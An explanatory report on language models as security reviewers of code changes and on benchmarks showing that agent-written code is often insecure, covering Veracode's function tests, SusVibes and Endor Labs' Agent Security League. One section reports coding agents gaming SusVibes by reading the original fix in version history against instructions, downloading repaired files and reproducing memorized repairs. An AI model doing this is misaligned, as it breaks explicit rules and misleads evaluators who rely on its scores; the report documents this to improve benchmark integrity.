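# Language models as security reviewers of code changes, and why code generated in one pass is often insecure

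## Code changes, vulnerabilities and how a reviewer is scored

Security review of a code change means checking a proposed edit to software for vulnerabilities before merging it into the main code. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should not allow, such as read another user's data. Human colleagues traditionally do this work with help from static analysis programs, which search code for known flaw patterns without running it. Language models now do a growing share of it, largely because they also write a growing share of the code. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a rise in monthly commits (saved sets of edits) on GitHub, the main host of shared software projects, from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that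 a model was reviewing every proposed change inside OpenAI by late 2025.

### One change, from request to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding model for a page where customers can open their invoices. The model reads a few files and writes the page in a single pass, with no separate review or correction. This is called one-shot generation. The code takes the invoice number from the web address, fetches the matching record from the database and displays it.

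A diff compares the old files with the new ones and lists the lines that the change adds, removes or alters. Here it might be thirty new lines in two files. The developer, or the model itself, then opens a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. It holds a description and discussion of the change, the commits behind it, the results of automated tests and the diff. Reviewers read the diff and either ask for corrections or approve it. After approval, someone merges the change into the shop's code.

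The automated tests in this example all pass. One logs in as a customer, opens that customer's invoice and checks the amount. Another requests an invoice number that does not exist and checks that an error page appears. The code is functionally correct, meaning that it passes the tests of what it is meant to do. But it looks up invoices in the database by number alone, without checking who owns them, so any customer can open another customer's invoice.

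This flaw is called an insecure direct object reference, and CodePath's teaching guide *Insecure Direct Object Reference* also introduces it with an invoice link. It belongs to broken access control, the top category in the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10, a widely used ranking of security risks in web applications. The fix can be one extra condition that requires the invoice to match the customer as well as the invoice number. A security test for the flaw would log in as one customer, request another's invoice and check that the request is refused. Code that passes both the functional and the security tests is secure and correct. In the example, nobody wrote the security test because the developer's request described what the page should do but not what it should refuse. The security company Veracode, among others, has measured how often generated code has gaps of this sort.

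A flaw like this is awkward to review because the problem is a missing line, and the diff alone doesn't show whether that line is needed. If the shop's database function, in a file outside the diff, already restricts every lookup to the logged-in customer, the same thirty lines are safe. Chen and colleagues describe a real case in an automation platform, where a change let users resume a saved run by supplying its identifier. The new code checked the user's access to the project in the web address, but an older, unchanged component then fetched the run without checking that it belonged to that project. Users of one project could therefore access another project's saved conversations.

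### What the reviewer sees

A session is one conversation with a model, and its context is everything in that conversation that the model can draw on. According to the AI company Anthropic, the context in its coding tool, Claude Code, contains the user's instructions, the files the model has read, the model's earlier responses and some material that never appears on the user's screen. A new session starts without the earlier conversation, even when it uses the same model. One model can therefore write a change in one session and review it in another. The three main kinds of model review differ in what the reviewing model's context contains.

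| Kind of review | In the reviewer's context | Absent from it |
|---|---|---|
| Same-session review | The request, the files read so far, the drafts and explanations, the finished code | Unchanged files that the session never opened |
| Fresh-context review of the diff alone | The diff and the review instructions | The writing conversation and all unchanged code |
| Fresh-context review with the whole repository | The diff, the review instructions and any project file the reviewer opens | The writing conversation |

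In the invoice example, a same-session reviewer may have already read the database function, but its context also contains its own explanation of why the page is finished. A reviewer with only the diff can suspect that the ownership check is missing, but needs access to the repository to open the function and check.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) puts a typical production session at more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and the finished product at 5,000 or fewer. Song's experiment tests whether removing the rest of the session changes the quality of the review. Anthropic recommends reviewing code in a fresh session, saying that the reviewer will not be biased toward code it just wrote.

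A fresh reviewer still starts with some context. In Claude Code, the usual way to get one is a subagent, a model session that another session starts for one task. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent normally receives its own standing instructions, the project's instruction files, a snapshot of the state of the repository, and a task message. The parent session writes that message. If the session that wrote the invoice page includes "access control is handled upstream" in the message, the reviewer receives part of the author's reasoning. A subagent can also start as a fork, which copies the whole parent conversation, so its review is closer to same-session review than an ordinary subagent's is. Song therefore separates two degrees of freshness: one group of reviewers gets the original request along with the finished work, and another gets only the work.

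Evidence is mixed on whether a reviewer should also have the surrounding code. For *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) collected 350 pull requests that human engineers had commented on and asked eight models to find the same issues. With the diff, a short summary and minimal metadata, the models found between 15% and 31% of them. When Kumar added excerpts of related code, and then information about the tests, all eight models did worse. At OpenAI, however, Trębacz and colleagues found that their GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms once it had access to the repository and could run code.

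Kumar's models received fixed prompts of 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, with extra excerpts that a program had selected in advance, while OpenAI's reviewer could look for what it needed. Kumar's explanation, diluted attention, is a little hard to believe at that length when several current models accept a million tokens. Poorly chosen excerpts seem at least as likely a cause. Neither result is specifically about security, and only one of Kumar's 350 pull requests was a security fix. OpenAI's comparison also changed repository access and code execution together, so the gain could come from either. Still, the contrast is a reason to look at both the model and its harness, the software that chooses what the model reads, which tools it has and how its answers are checked.

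### Precision, recall and false alarms

A reviewer can fail by missing a flaw or by reporting one that does not exist (a false positive). For example, if 10 of 100 changes contain a flaw, a reviewer might catch 6 of those and also flag 9 of the 90 clean changes.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed changes | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Clean changes | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

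Four measures follow from these counts:

- **Recall** is the share of real flaws that the reviewer reports: 6 of 10, or 60%.
- **Precision** is the share of reported flaws that are real: 6 of 15, or 40%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / (0.40 + 0.60), or 48%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of clean changes that the reviewer flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.

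Suppose 10 of 100 code changes are vulnerable, and a reviewer flags 6 of them along with 9 of the 90 clean ones. Most of its reports are false, even though it correctly passes nine clean changes in ten, because clean changes are so much more common. Accuracy is a poor measure here because the reviewer judges 87 changes correctly, while a program that approved everything would judge 90 correctly without finding a single vulnerability. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a detector that labels all 100 samples safe scores 99% because only one is vulnerable.

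The same arithmetic makes precision from one test hard to apply to another, because precision depends on the share of changes that are flawed. If half of 100 changes contain a flaw, a reviewer with 60% recall and a 10% false positive rate catches 30 and raises 5 false alarms, for a precision of 86%. If only 10 of 1,000 changes contain a flaw, the same reviewer catches 6 and raises 99 false alarms, and its precision falls below 6%. Benchmarks tend to have a much higher share of flawed code than ordinary work does. MalPR-Bench, which Chen and colleagues built, has 89 malicious pull requests and 50 harmless ones. They report how many of the harmless ones a reviewer blocks, which is a sounder figure to apply elsewhere than precision.

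In standard usage, which *SAGA* (2026) follows, "true positive rate" means recall, but some studies use it for precision. One is *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), from Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools. The study also uses "false positive rate" for the share of *reports* that are false. In the worked example, the standard true positive rate is 60% and Semgrep's is 40%, while the standard false positive rate is 10% and Semgrep's is 60%. The looser usage is understandable, because the standard false positive rate cannot be calculated without counting all the places where the reviewer rightly reported nothing. Nobody can count those when a reviewer lists individual findings in a large program.

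F1 gives missed flaws and false alarms equal weight, and people in the field disagree about whether they are equally bad. *RealVuln* (2026) favours recall because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders overlooked. For production systems and other high-risk settings, it proposes F3, a version of the score that gives recall nine times the weight of precision. The invoice reviewer's score rises from 48% on F1 to 57% on F3. For everyday use, Trębacz and colleagues accept somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because developers bypass a tool that raises too many false alarms. Their rule is to report a finding only if its expected benefit exceeds the effort of checking it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. At 40% precision, if a check takes half an hour and a false alarm wastes another half hour, a real finding has to save more than two hours to be worth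 reporting. A flaw that leaks customers' invoices would easily meet that threshold, but a misspelt comment would not.

Much of this disagreement stems from differences in where the reviewer is used. *RealVuln* acknowledges that equal weights may suit checks during development, where false alarms erode trust. Instructions also affect how readily a reviewer reports problems. OpenAI's team could steer its models to report anything from only the most critical and certain problems to as many findings as possible. Anthropic warns users that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

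### Reviewing a change and auditing a codebase

The discussion so far concerns reviewing a change to decide whether it is safe to merge. Chen and colleagues require the reviewer to find vulnerabilities that the pull request introduces or that an incomplete fix leaves open. The reviewer may read unchanged code to do so, but older, unrelated flaws are out of scope. An audit starts from the whole codebase, with no diff to narrow the search, so much of the difficulty is in finding the code to examine. In Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026), models were good at judging whether a particular entry point to an application was exploitable but poor at deciding where to look.

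Reviewing one change at a time can miss a vulnerability introduced over several commits, whereas an audit covers all the code involved. *CrossCommitVuln-Bench* (2026) assembles 15 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities of this kind in Python software. Two static analysis tools caught 2 of the 15 when scanning one commit at a time and 4 when scanning the full code. The sample is small and was chosen to be hard, and a language model might reason further than these tools, which match patterns. But any reviewer limited to one diff cannot see the parts of a flaw that are in other commits.

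Audits are harder to score because nobody has a complete list of the real flaws in live software. Researchers can check whether each report is true, but they can't tell how many flaws went unreported. Semgrep acknowledged this limit in its 2025 test on 11 open-source applications, which measures precision but not recall. For its 2026 test, the company used projects whose vulnerabilities its own researchers had already established.

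Some published evidence on model reviewers concerns pull requests, and some concerns existing code. MalPR-Bench and Anthropic's Code Review service deal with pull requests, while Semgrep's main tests and the AI-written vulnerability reports to the Firefox and curl projects deal with existing code. Results on one kind of work don't reliably predict results on the other. In 2025 Semgrep also ran Anthropic's security-review command, which was designed for pull requests, over three entire applications. It found one real flaw, far fewer than Claude Code had found in the same applications when Semgrep asked about one type of flaw at a time. This result is a good reason not to use the command for audits, but it is almost no evidence of how the command performs on a thirty-line diff.

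## Veracode's tests of single functions

Researchers began measuring the security of generated code soon after GitHub introduced Copilot, a tool that completes code as a programmer types. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave Copilot 89 programming scenarios in which a careless completion would contain a well-known flaw. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. In further trials on a database task, rewording the comments mattered less than whether the file already contained a safe or an unsafe query.

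*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 47 participants did security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities.

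The models in both studies are long obsolete. Veracode's test is similar to the Copilot study, but the company has repeated it on new models since July 2025.

### The tasks and the scores

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a set of 80 tasks. In each, the model completes a function from a comment describing its purpose. Every task has both a secure and an insecure solution, and the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode then runs its own static analysis tool on the code.

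The tasks cover four programming languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four types of flaw, with five tasks for each combination:

- SQL injection, where a user's input can become part of a command to the database.
- Cross-site scripting, where a web page treats untrusted text as code and runs it in a visitor's browser.
- Log injection, where unfiltered input reaches a program's log and can create false entries.
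- Insecure cryptography, where the code relies on an algorithm that is no longer safe.

Suppose the task is to find a customer by surname. The model can paste the surname into the text of the database command, which permits SQL injection, or pass it to the database separately as a value, which is safe. Both versions find the right customer when someone types an ordinary name, so an ordinary functional test would pass both.

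Veracode first reported results in *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), in which more than 100 models introduced a flaw in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55%. The overall pass rate was still 55% in spring 2026, after the company had tested over 150 models. The summer edition, *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), covers 11 new models and gives an average pass rate of 56%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 68%, while six scored between 50% and 53%.

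Veracode (2026) announced the current figures on 29 October 2026. The average was 62%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol scored highest, at 73% each. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, a blog post that checks the results in detail, Vonk (2026) reports that this edition covered 18 models and that the weakest scored between 44% and 50%.

Pass rates vary far more by type of flaw than by edition. The 2025 column below comes from ITPro's *Researchers tested over 100 leading AI models on coding tasks*, the spring column from Veracode's update, and the last two from Vonk.

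| Type of flaw | 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure cryptography | 85.6% | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 80.4% | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 13.5% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |

Java is the weakest language, at 31% in October, while the other three range from 57% to 64%. Veracode guesses that models have learned from a great deal of Java code that predates modern security practice.

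### An average that does not match its parts

Vonk noticed that the October figures are inconsistent. The 18 models' scores do average 62%, but the scores for the four flaw types average only 50.4% and those for the four languages 52.9%. Vonk suggests that Veracode may have used a different weighting or different numbers of tasks per category, but Veracode hasn't stated either.

If each flaw type still has the same number of tasks, as in the spring design, the table cannot cover the same 18 models as the headline figure. With 18% on cross-site scripting and 12.6% on log injection, the four types would average only 58% even if the scores on cryptography and SQL injection were perfect. The spring figures have a similar gap, since the flaw types average 49% but the overall rate is 55%.

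A likely explanation is that the breakdowns pool all the models Veracode has tested over the years, while the headline figure covers only the latest group. The October averages by model size, 55% for large models and 51% for small ones, are also too low for a group averaging 62%. If the pool held about 150 older models, the 18 new ones would need to pass roughly 43% of the cross-site scripting tasks to raise the pooled rate from 15% to 18%. The same calculation for all four flaw types gives the new models an average of about 60%, close to the published 62%. This is a rough reconstruction from rounded figures, and it doesn't explain why the average across languages differs from the average across flaw types. But if it is right, recent models have improved at cross-site scripting much more than the table suggests.

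The leaders' scores support the same conclusion without any assumption about pooling. Cryptography and SQL injection account for 40 of the 80 tasks, and cross-site scripting and log injection account for the other 40. A model that passed all of the first 40 would still need to pass about 18 of the others to reach 73%, so the leaders must pass at least 45% of the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks, about three times the average rate in the table.

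In spring, Veracode said that avoiding these two flaws requires following data through a program, which current models still couldn't do. The leading models' results make it hard to maintain that the tasks require an ability current models lack, but they don't prove that the models trace data well. A model can pass by cleaning all text before displaying or logging it, without working out where the text came from. Vonk cites Veracode's co-founder Chris Wysopal, who also does not think the gains on cross-site scripting prove that models know which inputs come from users and where they go.

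### How much the models have improved

In its October announcement, Veracode called 73% a record, above a previous high of 68%. But in November 2025 Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and called that the highest score to date. The best result therefore rose by one point in a year, which is less than the 1.25 points a single task is worth on an 80-task test.

The rise in the average from 56% to 62% is larger, but the July and October editions covered different sets of models, so some of the gain may come from which models Veracode chose to include. Successive models from one company make a better comparison. eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% in the summer edition. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73% in October, a gain of about nine tasks. That is probably real progress, but the test has only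 80 tasks. If they are treated as a random sample of similar work, a score of 73% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

An average over models is also of limited use to a developer, who normally works with one or two. In spring, the average was 55%, but GPT-5 models with extended reasoning (working through a problem before answering) scored 70% to 72%. Veracode suggests that the reasoning works like an internal code review, giving the model a chance to catch an insecure line before it answers. The test doesn't establish this, since reasoning models also tend to be newer and more capable in other ways.

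### What a pass or a failure means

Each of the 80 tasks in Veracode's test gives the model an opportunity to introduce one of four known flaws, and the 45% failure rate applies only to such tasks. Much ordinary code never builds a database command or writes a user's input to a log. The test therefore doesn't support the claim in Veracode's spring update that nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known vulnerabilities when the request includes no security guidance. The update also gives no score for human programmers on the same tasks, so the results don't show whether the models do worse than people.

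The test could be too lenient in other respects. It leaves out many kinds of vulnerability, including the missing ownership check that let one customer open another's invoice, so a model could score 100% and still write code with that flaw. Veracode also compares its security scores with a syntax pass rate, which is now close to 100% but measures only whether the code is well formed. A function can pass both checks and still return the wrong customer, so 73% is not the share of code that is both secure and correct.

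The scanner's errors also affect the scores. Veracode claims a false positive rate below 1.1% in its listing on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's store for business software. If that holds for these short functions, false alarms lower the leading models' scores by less than a percentage point, whether the rate is a share of clean functions or of reported flaws. The rate does not cover missed flaws, which would make the models look safer than they are. If the scanner missed one flaw in ten, for example, the leading models' true failure rate would be 30% instead of 27%.

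False alarms may be more common on isolated functions than in complete applications. A function that writes a name to a log is safe if the code calling it has already removed line breaks, but a scanner given only the function can't check this and may flag it anyway. The same problem affects a model reviewing a diff without the surrounding code.

Veracode also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells the scanner. According to Vonk, Veracode concluded in its October post that a mid-range model combined with the scanner beats a top model whose code nobody checks. In this test, that is nearly true by definition, because the same scanner grades the code. A developer who corrected everything it flagged would get a perfect score, even if it had missed some flaws. It would take an independent check to show how much safer the corrected code was.

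The scores are still good evidence that models often choose an insecure method when the request leaves the choice to them. The low scores for cross-site scripting and log injection have persisted through several editions, and the gap between those flaws and the other two is far too large for a small scanner error to explain. The scores are weaker evidence of how many vulnerabilities a team using those models will end up with.

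### Requests and frameworks

Veracode deliberately leaves requests for secure code out of its prompts. Its scores measure what a model does by default and don't measure how much such a request would help. Perry and colleagues' finding about careful prompting suggests that the request matters, but their participants chose their own prompts, and those who took more care may also have been better at spotting bad code.

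How much a security instruction helps probably depends on the flaw. A model told to use safe database queries can apply a standard technique within the function. Vonk expects an instruction to help less with log injection, because the model would need to see the data's whole route through the application. That is plausible for code spread over many files, but for a single function, an explicit request to remove line breaks from everything it logs might be enough.

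The frameworks that developers build applications on can also prevent flaws without any instruction to the model. Many modern web frameworks automatically convert untrusted text into a harmless form before putting it on a page, so a model that uses one in the normal way avoids most cross-site scripting. Vonk partly attributes the improvement in that category to models learning this safe pattern from more recent code. Framework defaults also explained much of the result in an April 2026 report by Amplifying.

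This makes it harder to treat a security score as a property of the model alone. The same model may write a safe page in a framework that cleans text automatically and an unsafe one in a framework that leaves this to the programmer. Existing code can also affect security, as the Copilot trials with safe and unsafe database queries suggested. Tests of single functions include little of this context, whereas a coding agent in a real repository works with a framework and thousands of lines of existing code.

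## The SusVibes benchmark: whole features that work but are insecure

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested coding agents in that larger setting. An agent is a model with a harness that lets it read and edit files and run commands. Vibe coding means describing the software you want to an agent and accepting the result with little review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 requests for features in 100 open-source Python projects. The average project has about 236,000 lines of code, and the average reference solution changes 175 lines.

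Each agent gets one attempt at a request, with up to 200 steps in which it can run its code and correct mistakes. But nobody reviews the finished change, so this is still one-shot generation.

### How a repaired flaw becomes a task

Each task starts from a commit in which a project's developers fixed a known vulnerability and added tests for it. Zhao and colleagues take the version just before the fix, in which the feature worked but was vulnerable, and have an agent delete the feature's code. A second agent, told not to mention security, writes a request for the missing feature in the style of an ordinary GitHub issue. A third agent then compares the fixed code with the request, line by line. If the fix contains anything the request doesn't at least imply, the researchers delete more code and repeat the process.

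One task comes from Django, a popular framework for building websites. The agent has to write `verify_password()`, which checks a typed password against the scrambled copy the site stores. Some accounts have no usable password, and the obvious code refuses those logins immediately. A real password check takes measurable time, and Django also takes longer to refuse a username that does not exist, so an unusually quick refusal reveals that the account is real. The repaired version runs a fake check for accounts with no usable password so that every refusal takes about the same time.

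Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, using the open-source harness SWE-agent, wrote the obvious version. Its code accepts the right password and rejects the wrong one, so it passes the functional tests, but it has the timing flaw.

Every task has two sets of tests. The functional tests, about 67 per task on average, come from the project as it stood before the repair. The security tests, about 3.5 per task, come from the repair, and the agent never sees them. The researchers run the agent's code once against the functional tests alone and once with the security tests added. They check each task in advance by running the tests on three versions of the project. The version without the feature must fail, the old vulnerable version must pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the repaired version must pass everything.

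Of about 20,000 recorded fixes, 200 met these conditions. Five software engineers then checked whether the security tests measured security or only matched details of the original fix. After they revised the tests, 186 tasks remained.

### Most of the working code was insecure

Zhao and colleagues published the current results at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. They paired three harnesses with four models. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code most often, on 57% of the tasks, but its code was both correct and secure on only 11.8%. About 106 of its 186 solutions worked and 22 of those were secure, so 79.3% of the working solutions were insecure.

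The average secure-and-correct score across all twelve pairings was about 8%, and the highest was 12.9%, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent. The models that wrote working code most often did not write the most secure code. On tasks that all four models solved, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's, although Gemini 2.5 Pro solved far fewer tasks in total.

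The 11.8% is a share of all tasks, including the 43% on which the agent's code didn't work, and Zhao and colleagues counted those failures as neither secure nor insecure. The 79.3% is more useful to a developer because it measures how often code that passes its tests still has the flaw.

### Security hints helped only a little

The requests don't mention security, but every agent's standing instructions in the main experiment included a general reminder to follow good security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger hints with Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent. In one, the agent had to pick the likely types of flaw from a standard catalogue before writing any code. In the other, they told the agent which type of flaw the task involved.

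| Instruction | Working | Secure and correct | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent picks likely flaw types | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Agent told the actual flaw type | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

Both hints raised the secure-and-correct score by about 3 points, which is five or six tasks. Picking flaw types also lowered the functional score by 7 points, or about 13 working solutions. Some insecure solutions became secure, but some that had been secure and correct stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may focus on security and neglect ordinary requirements.

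The gain is small and could be partly luck, since each figure comes from a single run. An earlier version of the study found no overall gain from hints. The result also comes from one model released in 2025, and newer models may make better use of the hints.

Still, knowing the type of flaw helped surprisingly little. When the agent picked the types itself, it chose about seven per task, and these included the right one for 56% of the solutions that worked but were insecure. An agent warned about timing differences, for example, still has to work out which line of a login function creates one.

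### Agents that looked up the answer

Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security tools, has run SusVibes on new commercial agents since early 2026 and publishes the scores as the Agent Security League. It uses an earlier, 200-task version of the benchmark but excludes 21 tasks from its scores because their security tests are too strict. One of these tests, from the Jinja project, requires an error message containing the words "Spaces are not allowed". One agent's broader check rejected the same dangerous input but failed the test because its error message was worded differently.

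Compagna (2026), in *Agent Security League*, traced some suspiciously high early scores to the projects' version history, which was still in the agents' working folders and included the original repair. Agents were told not to look at it, but SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the repair in 163 of the 200 tasks and scored 64% for secure and correct code. When Compagna counted those 163 solutions as failures, the score fell to 1.5%.

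The 1.5% probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without looking. In a later run under stricter rules, the same model scored 8.4% in Claude Code. But the inflated scores were still useless as a measure of secure coding. Inflated scores also appeared on the SusVibes researchers' own public leaderboard, where the top three entries fell from between 36% and 48% to between 1% and 6% when Compagna checked them.

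Even with the history hidden, some agents downloaded the repaired files from GitHub. Endor Labs responded by listing the forbidden shortcuts in detail and warning agents that it would check for them. It now searches each agent's log for signs of copying, compares the agent's code with the original repair and has a model judge the suspicious cases. The 21 overly strict tasks also help detect copying, because an agent that produces the exact wording of an error message has probably seen it before. Zhao and colleagues now delete the version history from their own test environments.

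Models can also reproduce a repair from their training data, and no change to the working folder can prevent that. Endor Labs counts these solutions as failures too. In Compagna (2026), *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3% if memorized solutions count as successes, but trails it by 32.4% to 37.4% if they don't. Counting them as failures seems right for a test of secure coding, because when a developer asks for a new feature, there is usually no published repair to reproduce.

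### Scores since the spring of 2026

*Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026), which launched the League in April, reported a best secure-and-correct score of 17.3%. By June the best score had reached 29%, according to *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026). The table below shows selected agents' scores since March. The first three rows come from the June edition of Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the last comes from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. The GPT-6 Astra result and a small correction to Fable 5.1's score come from Compagna (2026). The last column is the secure score divided by the working score.

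| Date | Agent | Working | Secure and correct | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| March | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 21.8% | 35% |
| April | Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| June | Cursor with Claude Fable 5 | 72.6% | 29.0% | 40% |
| By September | Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
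| September | Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| September | Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |
| November | Claude Code with Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

GPT-5.4's score here is higher than the 17.3% it had at launch, probably because Endor Labs corrected its scoring rules and re-evaluated the results in June. Agents have since improved at writing safe code by much more than a scoring change could explain, so Compagna's conclusion at the launch that they were not improving no longer holds. But more than half of the working solutions from Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were still insecure.

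Fable 5.2's higher share of 57% may not be a further improvement. Endor Labs removed 63 of its solutions because the model had memorized the original repair, compared with 17 for Fable 5.1. These removals probably explain much of the fall in Fable 5.2's working score. The remaining solutions also cover a different mix of tasks, so the two models' shares are not directly comparable.

Small differences near the top of the table are not meaningful either, because Endor Labs normally runs each agent once. When Compagna ran one agent ten times on the same 20 tasks, its secure score ranged from 25% to 35%. Compagna recommends allowing for an error of at least 2 to 3 points in any single score. Changing the harness can shift a score by more than that. Fable 5 scored 29% in Cursor but 19.6% in Claude Code, where frequent timeouts lowered its score.

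These results matter for review because the functional tests don't distinguish secure solutions from insecure ones. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) estimates the cost of reviewing the output of Fable 5.1's run. The agent produced 156 working solutions for $672. Reviewing them would cost $7,800 if an engineer paid $100 an hour spent half an hour on each. The half hour is a guess, but even at five minutes each, the review would cost more than the code.

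### Why one pass fails

There are several common explanations for why an agent writes working but insecure code in one pass, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The simplest explanation is that the request doesn't mention security. SusVibes leaves it out by design, and the invoice page request left it out too. There is good evidence that this matters in some settings. On BaxBench, a benchmark in which models build the server side of a new web application from a description, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56.1% for secure and correct code without a reminder and 68.6% with a warning about the specific risks of each task. In SusVibes, naming the flaw added only about 3 points to the score with a general reminder. Zhao and colleagues didn't test agents without the general reminder, so the full effect of leaving security out is unknown. But the omission alone can't explain most of the insecure solutions,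 since they persisted when the agent knew exactly which type of flaw to avoid.

Another explanation is that tests and training both reward code that works. SusVibes shows this for tests, since every task includes a vulnerable human version that passes all the functional tests. Haynes gives an example from Vyper, a programming language for blockchain contracts. Its compiler recorded the new length of a list before it had finished copying the contents. The fix reverses the two steps, but the functional tests pass in either order, so an agent that stops when they pass has no reason to notice the flaw.

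Compagna argues in *Is AI Coding Safe?* that models get plenty of feedback in training when code breaks but very little when it is insecure, because a vulnerability can go unnoticed until someone exploits it. This explanation is plausible and fits Zhao and colleagues' results. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro produced twice as much working code as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the share of working code that was secure rose much less. The explanation is still a conjecture, because neither source tested it by training models differently.

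In some cases, the agent can't tell what check is needed without reading another file. One SusVibes task concerns the error log of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The vulnerable version published the log through a function for static files that skips the login check, so anyone on the network could read the log. This isn't obvious from the file the agent has to edit. Fable 5.1 read the code for logins and static files before it changed anything, noticed the problem and made the log require a login. As of September, no other agent in the League had solved this task securely.

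It is less clear how often this happens. Claude Sonnet 4's secure-and-correct score in SWE-agent was 15.4% on tasks whose reference solution edits one file, but only 3% on tasks that edit more than two. Most of that drop occurs because the agent's code was less likely to work at all. With all four models in SWE-agent combined, 58 of the 204 working solutions to single-file tasks were secure (28%), compared with 10 of 45 for tasks with several files (22%). A difference that small could easily be chance. The number of edited files is also a poor guide to where the missing information is. In the Home Assistant task, the agent had to read files that it didn't need to edit.

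Another conjecture is that models copy unsafe patterns from their training data. The data does contain such patterns, and Veracode offered the same explanation for its low Java scores. But none of these studies traced a flaw in generated code to a specific training example. The League's results complicate the idea, because models had sometimes memorized the repaired version of a project's code. Public code contains both mistakes and their corrections, and it is not known what makes a model reproduce one rather than the other.

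Finally, a single change involves many decisions, and one mistake is enough to make it insecure. Suppose a feature requires ten independent security decisions and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With twenty decisions, it is about 36%. An agent can be reliable on each decision and still produce many insecure features. In another SusVibes task, an agent's code stored the maximum age of a user's login and read when the login began, but never compared the two, so logins didn't expire.

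The calculation is correct, but its numbers are only illustrative, and real decisions are not independent. If an agent's mistakes tend to occur together, for example because it has misunderstood a project, more than 60% of its changes will be free of them. SusVibes can't measure this because its security tests normally look for only one historical flaw per task. A solution that passes may contain a different mistake elsewhere in its 175 lines.

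### Tasks chosen because people had failed

The main objection to SusVibes is that it includes only features that human developers had once implemented insecurely. Much ordinary programming offers no comparable opportunity to introduce a vulnerability. Zhao and colleagues write that users who accept code after it passes its functional tests will be left with a vulnerability around 80% of the time. That rate holds for tasks like these, but the benchmark gives no reason to expect a similar rate in everyday work.

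The selection also rules out a comparison with people. A task is in the benchmark only if the original developers' code fails its security tests, so the developers score zero and even the weakest agent beats them. Nobody knows how many similar features the same developers wrote safely, so their zero is no fairer a measure of them than the 79.3% is of agents.

Some of the League's summaries overstate the problem further. Compagna describes nearly nine in ten solutions from GPT-5.4, the best agent at launch, as vulnerable. But 37% of its solutions didn't work, and a solution has to work to count as secure. Of those that did work, 72% were insecure. The League's scores may also be slightly too low, because it still uses the older security tests and leaves out only the worst cases. When the five engineers reviewed those tests, they judged that 44% might reject some unusual but secure solutions.

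The closest comparable benchmark is SecureVibeBench, which Zhao and colleagues discuss under its earlier name, SecureAgentBench. Like SusVibes, it takes its tasks from repaired vulnerabilities in real projects, checks function as well as security, and can require edits to several files. Its tasks are smaller and less varied, with an average reference solution of 42.5 lines and 11 types of flaw, compared with 175 lines and 79 types in SusVibes. The main limitation of both benchmarks is that their tasks start from known vulnerabilities, so they are better for comparing agents on difficult work than for estimating how much of a company's code is insecure.

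## Later turns and patches: can a model repair insecure code?

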